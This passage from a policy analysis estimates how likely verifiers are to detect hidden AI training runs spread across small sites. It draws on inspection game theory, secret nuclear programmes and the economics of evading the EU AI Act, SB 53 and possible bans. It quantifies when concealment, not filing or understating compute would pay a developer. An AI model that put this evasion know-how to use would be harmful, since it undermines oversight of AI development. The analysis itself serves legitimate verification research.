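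The best length here is two years only because of the value chosen for c. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, c would be about 0.005 for a core team of 20 people, and the best length would be more than six years.

In a real dispersed run, using more sites increases the total site-years, because averaging over more replicas wastes more work. Finishing the 34-site run in six months takes about 625 sites, and the formula gives a 92% chance of detection. Interpolating between Rahman's smaller runs suggests that finishing in four years would take only about 12 sites, with a 28% chance of detection. So for a run of this size, hurrying is very risky, and taking longer than two years lowers the chance of detection only a little.

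For a small run, using more sites can lower the chance of detection by shortening the training. At the same rates, two sites running for two years have an 11% chance of detection, nearly all of it from the core team. Five sites could do the same training in one year with a 7% chance.

Investigators also take time to get from a clue to a site, which is the best argument for a developer to train quickly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the ideal warning sign as both early and reliable. Chip-smuggling cases have taken about a year. At that pace, only clues from the first year of a two-year run would lead investigators to a site before training ended, which lowers the 29% chance of detection to about 20%. For the six-month run on 625 sites, the 92% would mostly be a chance of punishment afterwards, unless investigators had noticed the purchases well before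 training began.

### Challenge inspections

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that Rahman recommends. But Koopmanschap and Barten list them as a check on known facilities, not as a way to find hidden ones. MIRI's proposal would let the United States and China inspect each other's sites on suspicion or at random.

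Random inspections would be very unlikely to find any of the sites. As a precedent, Rahman cites the arrangement under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. At that rate, inspectors would make 36 visits during a two-year run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has up to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts. If the 34 sites were among 30,000 such buildings and inspectors chose at random, the chance of visiting at least one site would be about 4%. But the sites are smaller than 100 kilowatts and could be in ordinary commercial buildings. Among a million candidates, the chance would be 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 20,000 visits for a 50% chance of finding one.

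Inspectors need leads, which a screening method based on power records or chip sales might provide. If the method flagged 90% of the real sites and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent buildings, it would flag about 31 real sites and 10,000 innocent ones out of a million buildings. Thirty-six visits to flagged buildings would have about a 10% chance of finding a real site, roughly 85 times better than picking buildings at random. Over 99% of the visits would still disturb someone innocent.

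Once inspectors have found one site, raiding it alone warns the owner without stopping the training, because Decoupled DiLoCo and similar methods let a run continue when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

### How each side reacts to the other

The analysis so far assumes that the verifier searches at a fixed rate. In practice, the developer will take the inspection rate into account, and the verifier will anticipate this when setting the rate. Game theorists call this an inspection game. As *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) recounts, Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced such games to study how the Cold War superpowers could monitor arms control agreements.

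*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's version of the inspection game, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side can count the inspections and may violate once. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the same period.

In a game with two periods and one inspection, the evader scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none. If the inspector visits in the first period, the evader can safely violate in the second. If the inspector saves the visit, the evader will not risk a violation in the second period. Let y be the chance of an early visit. The evader's expected score is (1 − y) − y, or 1 − 2y, for violating in the first period and y for waiting. The inspector does best by making the two equal, which gives y = 1/3. The inspector should therefore visit early one time in three and otherwise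 save the visit.

A training run lasts for months, so it can't fit between inspections in this way. Dresher's game better fits brief events, such as a chip delivery. It also shows the danger of an annual quota, since an evader who has counted 18 visits by September knows the rest of the year is safe.

Maschler (1966) later generalized the games by dropping the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in 2002. Researchers have applied the games to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

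The simplest inspection game has a single round and four quantities:

- g is what the evader gains from an undetected violation.
- f is what the evader loses if caught.
- c is the cost of an inspection. (It has nothing to do with the core-team rate above.)
- d is the damage that the verifier prevents by catching a violation.

Assume that an inspection always catches a violation. If the verifier never inspected, the evader would violate. If the verifier always inspected, the evader would comply, and the inspections would be a waste of money. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. The verifier inspects with a probability q that makes the evader indifferent between violating and complying:

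(1 − q) × g − q × f = 0, so q = g ÷ (g + f)

The evader violates with a probability v that makes the verifier indifferent between paying for an inspection and risking the damage:

v × d = c, so v = c ÷ d

Suppose g is $100 million, the penalty f is $300 million, c is $1 million and d is $100 million. The verifier then inspects 25% of the time, and the evader violates 1% of the time. If the penalty triples to $900 million, inspections fall to 10%. Violations stay at 1% because the violation rate is c ÷ d, which does not depend on f.

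In this game, higher penalties reduce inspections but not violations. If the verifier kept inspecting 25% of the time after the penalty rose, the evader would stop violating altogether. The verifier would then save money by inspecting less, until violating was just worth the risk again. Only cheaper inspections or greater damage from violations would make violations less frequent.

That result depends on the verifier deciding each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. If the verifier can instead announce an inspection rate and stick to it, a rate slightly above g ÷ (g + f) makes violating unprofitable on average, so a rational evader always complies. Maschler introduced this idea, which *Recursive Inspection Games* calls "inspector leadership". In the example, the verifier's expected cost per round falls from $1 million to slightly over $250,000. Larger penalties also become useful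 again, because tripling the fine lets the verifier announce a rate just above 10% and still deter everyone.

It is hard to keep inspecting at the announced rate when every inspection finds nothing. The parties to a treaty could write the rate into its text, pay for the inspections in advance and publish the number of visits, while keeping the choice of sites secret.

Real inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls this an imperfect inspection game, in which a visit catches a violation only with probability β. The inspection rate needed for deterrence then rises to g ÷ (β × (g + f)). In the example, even constant inspection fails to deter if β is below 25%. The probability may well be that low if an inspector who finds 16 legal chips can't connect them to a larger run.

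### How much detection is enough

The same threshold applies to P, the detection probability of a whole run. Ignoring the cost of the run itself, evasion has a negative expected value once P exceeds g ÷ (g + f). If p is 1%, the 34-site run reaches this threshold when the penalty is about 2.4 times the gain. If p is 0.1%, the penalty has to be 29 times the gain.

Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell applied a similar idea to cryptography in 2007. Earlier protocols were mostly designed for participants who would either follow the rules while snooping or cheat in any way possible. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but fears exposure. Their protocols guarantee that honest participants notice cheating with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. The protocols run much faster because this factor can be well below 100%.

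A company with customers to lose and executives who could be prosecuted is close to a covert adversary, which may cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Even a high P may not stop a government that expects no serious punishment. Cryptographers can prove a minimum chance of detection, while a verifier searching for hidden sites can only estimate p.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers what seems to be the closest published game model of hidden AI development. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause, and each can secretly continue. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond before it is too late. The chance of a timely finding is

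1 − e^(−m × w)

This has the same form as the time formula above, without the sites. In Gan's example, continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2

which requires P to be at least 32%. With a 12-month window, that takes one finding every 31 months on average. The corresponding p would be about 17% for a run with two sites, 1.1% for 34 sites and 0.06% for 625.

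A cheater who faces a 32% chance of detection still succeeds 68% of the time. That risk deters the cheater only if they weigh the odds as the model assumes. The verifier would need six times as much monitoring to hold the chance of success to 10%.

The required monitoring also grows as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme would catch up with the frozen frontier faster. For the country that is behind, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, and the monitoring rate has to double. Each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from cooperation. In Gan's example of a planned 36-month pause, the required monitoring reaches that limit after 18.9 months, but never reaches it if monitoring costs half as much. A secret programme started from month 31.8 onwards would not catch up before the pause ended.

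Gan's payoffs are invented, as the paper says, so 32% is not an estimate for any real treaty. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it does not cover the deniable 16-chip room. More generally, a finding deters only if the other side would respond to it. In the example, the other side gains more by restarting development than by continuing to wait, but a country that feared the race more than falling behind might do nothing.

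### When inspections reveal too much

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that monitoring can also threaten the security of the country being monitored, and that this threat explains why arms control is so rare. The transparency that assures a rival of the country's compliance can, for example, show the rival what to attack.

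In Gan's example, cooperation is possible at the start of the pause only while the cost of monitoring stays below about 1.7 times the baseline. If the secrets that inspectors might learn were worth three quarters as much to each country as the monitoring itself costs, the total cost would exceed that limit and neither country would sign a deal.

Challenge inspections suffer from this problem more than most kinds of monitoring, because they are meant to search undeclared sites. An evader could hide a few hundred chips in a military base or weapons laboratory, where admitting foreign inspectors would risk exposing secrets. If the treaty exempts such sites, the evader can use them without facing inspection. Inspector leadership has a similar drawback, because when it works, everyone complies, and every inspection exposes somebody's secrets without finding a violation.

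AI may not ease the trade-off between detecting violations and limiting what inspectors learn. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an American-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect violations but also let them infer more about everything else they saw. Limiting what they see leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

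In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in declared data centres and using a separate, jointly checked data centre to analyse confidential records without revealing them. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that dispersed training will become almost as efficient as training in one place, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too.

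Privacy-preserving hardware doesn't help a verifier find undeclared sites. States can look for those with satellite images and intelligence operations, which need no permission. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show the broad shape of another country's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. A national programme with hundreds of thousands of chips might show up in such figures, but thirty-four rooms that draw about half a megawatt between them would not.

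## What secret nuclear programmes gave up to stay hidden

Governments have tried to hide nuclear weapons programmes for decades, and a good deal is now public about how they did it. These cases show how much speed and output states will give up for secrecy, and how often secrecy still fails.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country has promised not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the hardest step towards a bomb is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium is enriched in enrichment plants and plutonium is made in reactors, so a cheating state has to hide one of these facilities. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of material from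 a plant under regular IAEA inspection. States that cheated built separate plants instead, and until the 1990s inspections covered only plants that governments had declared.

### Iraq's outdated method

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq set out to enrich uranium in secret. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned as too expensive. Centrifuges are far more efficient, but when Iraq later worked on them, it needed foreign experts and imported parts. Its own factories could make much of the equipment for electromagnetic separation. Western governments also paid little attention to that technique because they considered it obsolete.

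This choice made Iraq's programme slower and more labour-intensive. Thousands of people worked on it, but the electromagnetic plants had not produced enough material for a single bomb by the time the Gulf War began in January 1991.

IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq throughout its secret nuclear programme. According to Baker, some of the work went on in buildings next to the ones they inspected. It came to light only after the American-led coalition had won the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers than usual. That near miss led to the Additional Protocols, agreements that let the IAEA ask for access to almost any location in a country.

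Iraq was willing to give up concealment once it was in a hurry. After invading Kuwait, it planned to seize uranium from a reactor that the IAEA was monitoring, but it dropped the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

### Syria's undefended reactor

Syria built a reactor of North Korean design at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. It stood above ground in a plain building, without the air defences that would have marked the site as important. Syria could have defended a declared reactor openly, but inspectors would have visited it. Secrecy was therefore the reactor's only protection. Israel identified the building in 2007, and Israeli jets destroyed it that September.

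The political scientist Vipin Narang says in MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* that Syria's president had come "within weeks of the finish line". The finish line was a reactor ready to run. A bomb was much further off, because Syria would still have had to operate the reactor and then separate the plutonium.

Syria's cover story was poor. Between 2002 and 2006 it bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, which it said was for shielding hospital radiation therapy rooms. Baker notes that the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and that Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed and destroyed its reactor. But Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the bombing, and the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" housed one.

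### Iran's small plant under a mountain

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while Iran planned around 50,000 for its main plant at Natanz, which was under IAEA inspection. Fordow was too small to supply a power station with fuel, which was one reason Western governments thought it had a military purpose. A weapons programme needs a much smaller plant than a power station, so Fordow's size would have been only a minor drawback if Iran wanted a bomb.

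Iran told the IAEA about its Fordow plant in September 2009, shortly before Western leaders publicly revealed it. Baker cites a report that Iran did so only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. Tips from intelligence agencies had also led inspectors to Iran's first two undeclared sites, although a dissident group usually gets the credit.

Fordow's location inside a mountain remained useful after the site was exposed. The plant started enriching uranium two years later, and the United States used its heaviest bunker-busting bombs when it attacked the site in June 2025.

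### North Korea's undeclared plants

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which is easy to see from above. The country pursued uranium enrichment while the agreement was in force (Shaw, 2022, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*).

Outsiders had great trouble finding North Korea's centrifuge plants. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reported that no evidence of one had emerged by July 2008. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), it was built so fast that most specialists assumed North Korea had built one before. Outsiders had also been looking in the wrong places. American intelligence had known since 1996 of an underground site at Hagap and suspected it was a reactor, among other possibilities. One analyst later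 concluded that it was an archive for the ruling party.

The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) gave the location of another suspected plant and reported that American intelligence had been watching it for more than a decade. If so, the surveillance began when the public still had no evidence of any plant. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) was still significantly uncertain whether Kangson was an enrichment plant. North Korea itself provided stronger evidence in September 2024, when it published photographs of its leader touring a centrifuge hall. In *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, the same institute says the photographs appear to show Kangson, which has grown since 2018.

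North Korea needed a second set of buildings, guards and staff to run a second plant away from Yongbyon. There is little sign that it gave up much else, or that it lost anything when the site became known.

### Which losses came from secrecy

A secret programme may be slow or expensive for reasons other than secrecy. Secrecy explains the losses only to the extent that the same state, with the same industry and under the same embargo, could have done better in the open. None of these governments has published reliable spending figures, so the losses are easier to describe in time and output than in money.

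| Programme | Lost to secrecy | Lost for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Some of the years spent on an inefficient method | Access to centrifuge parts, because of export controls; time, through poor organisation |
| Syria | The chance to defend its reactor | Independence, since it relied on a North Korean design |
| Iran | A plant big enough for civilian fuel | Efficiency, since sanctions left it with old centrifuge designs; part of the cost of tunnelling, which also protected the plant from air attack |
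| North Korea | The savings from using a single site | Money and equipment, because of poverty and sanctions |

Iraq is the case where the effect of secrecy is hardest to separate from other causes. Export controls made centrifuge parts hard to buy, and ordering them could also have exposed the programme, so both the controls and the need for secrecy pushed Iraq towards the older method. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests another cause. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that a state has to know how to run a research programme, and that domestic political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

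Libya had the money to buy centrifuge technology from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built Pakistan's enrichment plant. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a raid on a South African engineering firm that had spent three years building a processing system for the network. Investigators found 200 tons of equipment, worth about $33 million, packed in shipping containers. Libya gave up its programme without ever having a working plant, but secrecy explains little of that failure.

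Smuggled chips in China are a similar case, since their high price reflects an embargo more than the buyers' need for secrecy.

### One success in ten attempts

In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang distinguishes four strategies states use to pursue nuclear weapons. Hedgers develop the technology but stop short of a weapon. Sprinters build one openly, as fast as they can. States in sheltered pursuit rely on a powerful ally that tolerates the programme, and hiders try to finish before anyone finds out.

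Of the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's (2024) review of the book *Seeking The Bomb*. MIT News reports that 19 countries tried to build nuclear weapons and ten got them, including six sprinters and three sheltered states. Unless some countries appear in two categories, these figures imply that every country that tried without hiding succeeded.

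The gap exaggerates how much hiding hurts a programme's chances, because weak states are the ones that hide. Nobody could stop the United States or China from building a bomb, and Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had protectors. Narang counts North Korea as sheltered by China, which helps explain why exposure did it so little harm. States without such protection hide because others can bomb or sanction them, and they would probably have failed more often whatever they did.

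South Africa also had advantages that an evader under a global treaty would lack. It built its weapons in the 1980s and revealed them in 1993, after dismantling them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991, so the IAEA had no general right to inspect its plants while it was building the bombs. Narang adds that the United States did not have a good view of the Southern Hemisphere. American officials suspected a weapons programme but had little concrete information.

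A failure rate of nine in ten does not imply a 90% chance of detection, because some secret programmes ended for other reasons. Yugoslavia, for example, cancelled a programme that the IAEA had failed to notice. Other programmes may have succeeded without anyone finding out. Baker expects few of these, because a bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know of it, and because new governments often reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are weaker for AI. A hidden model could help its owner with research or espionage for years without anyone else knowing it existed.

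Narang's theory predicts a state's strategy from the threats it faces, its alliances, its domestic politics and its vulnerability to attack. Narang says the theory fits over 85% of past cases. Switzer calls it a heuristic rather than a testable model, objecting among other things that a state's trust in its protector matters more than a signed defence pact. Its forecast still seems sound. Shaw reports that Narang expects many future states seeking nuclear weapons to hide their programmes, because most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable to attack or sanctions.

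### Kemp's case that hiding is cheap

Kemp's work suggests that the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency has largely disappeared for uranium enrichment. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his comparison of two plants. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough material for one bomb a year. Kemp put the price of such a plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million, less than the cost of the hardware for Rahman's 34-site training run.

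A state gives up nothing by choosing a small machine if it is also the most efficient one. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states can build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

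Kemp also considers secret centrifuge plants extremely hard to detect. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008), Kemp proposed searching for the plants that supply centrifuges with uranium, since these might be easier to find. In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp noted that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from its traces in the environment.

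Few secret nuclear programmes have stayed hidden, even if hiding one requires little sacrifice. This is partly because many did not build the kind of plant Kemp describes. Iraq relied mainly on a method that was easier to detect, Syria built a reactor, and Libya ordered its equipment from a smuggling network that investigators could trace. Iran and North Korea did build centrifuge plants, but foreign intelligence found Iran's Fordow plant before it was running and watched North Korea's Kangson site for years. Even when a building looks ordinary from above, people and suppliers can reveal what it is for.

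The discoveries that Kemp's critics can cite don't show how many small plants a verifier would miss, because undiscovered plants can't be counted. They do suggest that making a plant cheaper and smaller reduces the chance of detection less than its size alone would imply.

Kemp's argument best fits hidden training runs at the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, where hiding adds only about a fifth to the hardware cost. A hidden run at 10^26 FLOP is more like Iraq's case, because small sites and slow connections make it very inefficient.

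### Counting chips and counting uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting. States report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the reports by measuring, weighing and sampling the material. Baker proposes similar accounts for advanced AI chips. A chip at an undeclared site must have come either from secret production or from a declared place, so a verifier could monitor chip factories, spot-check serial numbers in data centres and film chips in transit. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to use large numbers of chips in secret.

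Chips are easier to control at the source than uranium. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Uranium mines, processing equipment and nuclear plants are spread much more widely. The states that cheated on nuclear inspections built a separate supply of material, but hardly any AI evaders could build a separate chip industry. Most would have to divert chips after production or use chips that the first count had missed.

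But an accounting system designed to catch large diversions could easily miss the few hundred chips that the 34-site run needs. Developers can also rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, whereas no one rents enrichment plants to anonymous customers.

Once found, chips are also weaker evidence of a violation than nuclear equipment. An undeclared enrichment plant has almost no innocent explanation, while a room with 16 chips has many. War on the Rocks places AI computing between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster is as visible as other heavy industry, but it can serve both commercial products and military programmes at the same time. A small site is harder to spot and still has plausible innocent uses, so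 it is much closer to the fermenter.

Uranium also leaves traces. IAEA inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A developer who moves the servers out before an inspection leaves no similar traces in the room.

Inspectors have relied heavily on intelligence tips to find secret nuclear plants. The IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared plants, but it has no comparable process for finding undeclared ones. It has investigated secret plants in four countries, and its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the plants in any of them. Intelligence tips were the main or only reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the agency had special powers after the war. A chip register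 would probably have the same weakness with chips that were never entered in it.

Baker nevertheless reaches a "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties. The stronger inspections introduced after Iraq have had no known major failure, but they are nearly untested, because only Iran is known to have pursued a weapon while they applied to it. Baker's optimism also depends on finding better ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on setting up an incomplete system that governments can strengthen later.

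### A fixed target and a moving one

A weapon needs a fixed amount of nuclear material. The IAEA calls its estimate of that amount a "significant quantity", though critics think its estimates are several times too high. Iraq's inefficient plants would have produced the same material as efficient ones if they had run for long enough. A bomb programme can therefore accept years of delay to stay hidden and still get its weapon.

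A developer trying to build the best AI models can't accept slower progress to stay hidden unless a treaty holds back the whole industry. The comparison with Iraq's nuclear programme can therefore make slow evasion look more attractive than it is.

The comparison works better if the evader wants a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system, rather than a lead over rivals. War on the Rocks notes that more efficient algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing buys. A fixed target therefore takes less computing to reach as algorithms improve. Nextgov quotes Kemp making a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose technology has stood still while states have become more capable. But time helps an AI evader more in this respect than it helped any nuclear one, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a training run needs, while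 a bomb needs the same amount of material however good a state's industry becomes.

The reasons to cheat may also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. War on the Rocks describes its use of arms control as "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements last partly because each side accepts that the other can destroy it, so a few extra weapons would change little. A government might accept a concealment ratio of 10 or more if a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly.

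## When evasion pays under reporting rules and under bans

How high a concealment ratio a developer will accept depends on what it would lose by obeying the law. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice of this kind. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. Becker wrote the expected gain as

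expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U a function that turns money into satisfaction.

For a developer, plain sums of money are enough for a first estimate. Under a reporting duty, hiding a run pays if

E + P × (F + L) < C

and under a ban it pays if

E + P × (F + L) < G

- E is the extra cost of hiding the run.
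- P is the detection probability.
- F is the penalty.
- L is what the developer loses if the verifier stops the run.
- C is the cost of complying with the reporting duty.
- G is the value of the model minus the cost of training it openly.

A developer loses the same amount by evading a reporting duty as by evading a ban. Obeying the reporting duty requires only paperwork and testing, while obeying the ban means giving up the whole model.

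### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of obeying the European rules, which governments were still negotiating. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the estimate was about €1 million: €480,000 for extra internal testing, €140,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For 10^26 FLOP, it was €1.4 million.

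The Future Society calls these sums negligible, at 0.42% and 0.07% of the €234 million it assumes a developer invests in a 10^25 FLOP model, including a year of salaries. But the hardware for a slow, open two-year run costs only about $10 million, and the larger sum, about €1 million, is roughly a tenth of that.

The estimate is too high in some respects and too low in others. It prices a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other proposals then under discussion, and it assumes San Francisco salaries. But it leaves out some duties in the final law. One of these, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's summary, is adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure. Good security could cost far more than €1 million, though a developer with a valuable model would want much of it anyway. The Future Society also favours stricter regulation, so it had some reason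 to prefer a low figure.

The closest cost estimate for American rules is for the Commerce Department's proposal to carry out Executive Order 14110, which would have required quarterly reports on large models and clusters. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that the official estimate implied 333 hours of work a year for each of 15 companies. At a lawyer's average wage of about $100 an hour, that is $33,000. Industry groups called this estimate much too low, and the head of a payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year. California's SB 53 requires different documents, but its cost is probably in the same broad range.

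At a concealment ratio of 3 and a price premium of 50%, hiding a 10^25 FLOP run raises its cost from $10 million to $45 million. The developer would spend an extra $35 million to avoid a compliance cost of about $1 million, so hiding wouldn't pay even if detection were impossible.

At 10^26 FLOP the extra cost is about $3.7 billion before any premium. Faster connections might reduce it to around $150 million, which is still about a hundred times the estimated cost of compliance.

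Compliance could cost enough to justify hiding if it delayed a product. If a model would earn $10 million a week, a month's delay would cost more than the $35 million. But neither the European nor the Californian law makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model.

### The option of not filing

A developer can break the EU AI Act or SB 53 by training in an ordinary data centre and not telling the regulator. This is much cheaper than evading either law with the hardware Rahman prices.

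Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires computing clusters to be registered, so there is no official list of hardware to compare with a developer's account of its training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, notes that both laws place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

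The European notification duty can begin before training does. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, developers should estimate their total compute before a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. A dishonest developer can therefore break the rule at the planning stage, when few people outside the company know about the run. Verifying both declared and undeclared runs remains difficult, and the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the problem.

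For a developer who simply doesn't file, E is close to zero. If it also keeps the model after getting caught, L is zero too, and the rule reduces to

P × F < C

The European law allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The table assumes that compliance costs one million in the local currency and that the developer pays the maximum fine once.

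| Law | Maximum fine | Not filing pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 100% |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 7% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.2% |

If compliance with SB 53 costs only $100,000, the Californian figure falls to 10%. A regulator could also multiply the fine by counting several violations. The American penalties are still small for any company able to train at this scale, but the European fine should deter a large company even if detection is very unlikely.

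A well-known developer would struggle to hide a failure to file. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If one of them released a leading model without filing, the omission would be obvious. Understating its compute would be safer than not filing, although employees could still report it, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

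Developers also have lawful ways to reduce their duties. Some of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, although it must still meet all its duties if the Commission disagrees. These options make evasion less attractive to the developers with the strongest grounds for objecting to the rules.

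Scattering hardware adds little protection under such laws. It would deprive investigators of one clue, a large data centre, but data centres have many lawful uses, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone trained an unreported model there. The incentives change when the regulator also counts hardware.

| | Nobody registers clusters | Clusters above 16 H100s need registration |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Not filing is cheap; scattering the chips is unnecessary | Scattering costs about $35 million to save about $1 million |
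| Ban | An ordinary data centre can hide the run among lawful uses | Scattering, or one unregistered building, can pay if the model is valuable enough |

The second column depends on a low registration threshold. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at about 100,000 H100s. Even an open 10^26 FLOP run that finishes in three months needs only about 16,000, so a developer could have stayed far below the threshold without splitting the run.

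### How valuable a banned model has to be

Under a ban, the $35 million in extra costs no longer competes with a $1 million compliance bill. For a 10^25 FLOP run, the developer spends $45 million whatever happens. If it escapes detection, it gets a model worth V. If the verifier catches it, it loses the model and pays the penalty. Evasion therefore pays if

V > (45 + P × F) ÷ (1 − P)

with all sums in millions of dollars. This assumes that the verifier always acts before the developer gets any use from the model. The table shows how valuable the model has to be.

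| Detection probability | No penalty | Penalty of $100 million | Penalty of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $46 million | $49 million | $77 million |
| 29% | $63 million | $104 million | $470 million |
| 50% | $90 million | $190 million | $1.1 billion |
| 90% | $450 million | $1.35 billion | $9.5 billion |

The first two probabilities are for 34 sites, with a 0.1% or 1% chance of finding each one. With a 29% chance of detection and a $100 million penalty, hiding pays for any developer who values the model at more than $104 million.

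Becker mentions a common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and finds that no prominent theory explains it. In hidden training, a higher chance of being caught deters more than a larger penalty because a developer that is caught also loses its model. A 3% chance of a $1 billion penalty and a 29% chance of a $100 million penalty both have an expected cost of about $30 million, but the break-even value is $77 million with the first and $104 million with the second.

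Evasion is much easier to justify at the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The hardware costs $2.4 million, including a 50% premium. If the chance of detection is 2% and the penalty is $100 million, the model has to be worth only about $4.5 million for evasion to pay. At 10^26 FLOP, it has to be worth at least $3.8 billion on Rahman's assumptions, even with no chance of detection. Faster connections might lower that figure to $250 million.

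In all these cases, V is the model's value compared with the best legal alternative. Becker's theory implies that better legal opportunities reduce crime, and the apparent fall in chip smuggling after the H20 became legal again fits this. A ban that left developers with useful legal models would similarly give them less reason to cheat.

A ban also changes V directly. A company can't openly sell a banned model, which removes most of the usual income. But if rivals obey the ban, a hidden model gives its owner a larger lead than the same model would today. Companies probably care more about the lost sales, while governments probably care more about the lead.

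### Licences and release reviews

Several proposals fall between a reporting duty and a ban. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models in 2023. Under a licensing system, a developer may have to wait for a decision and may get a refusal, so hiding pays if
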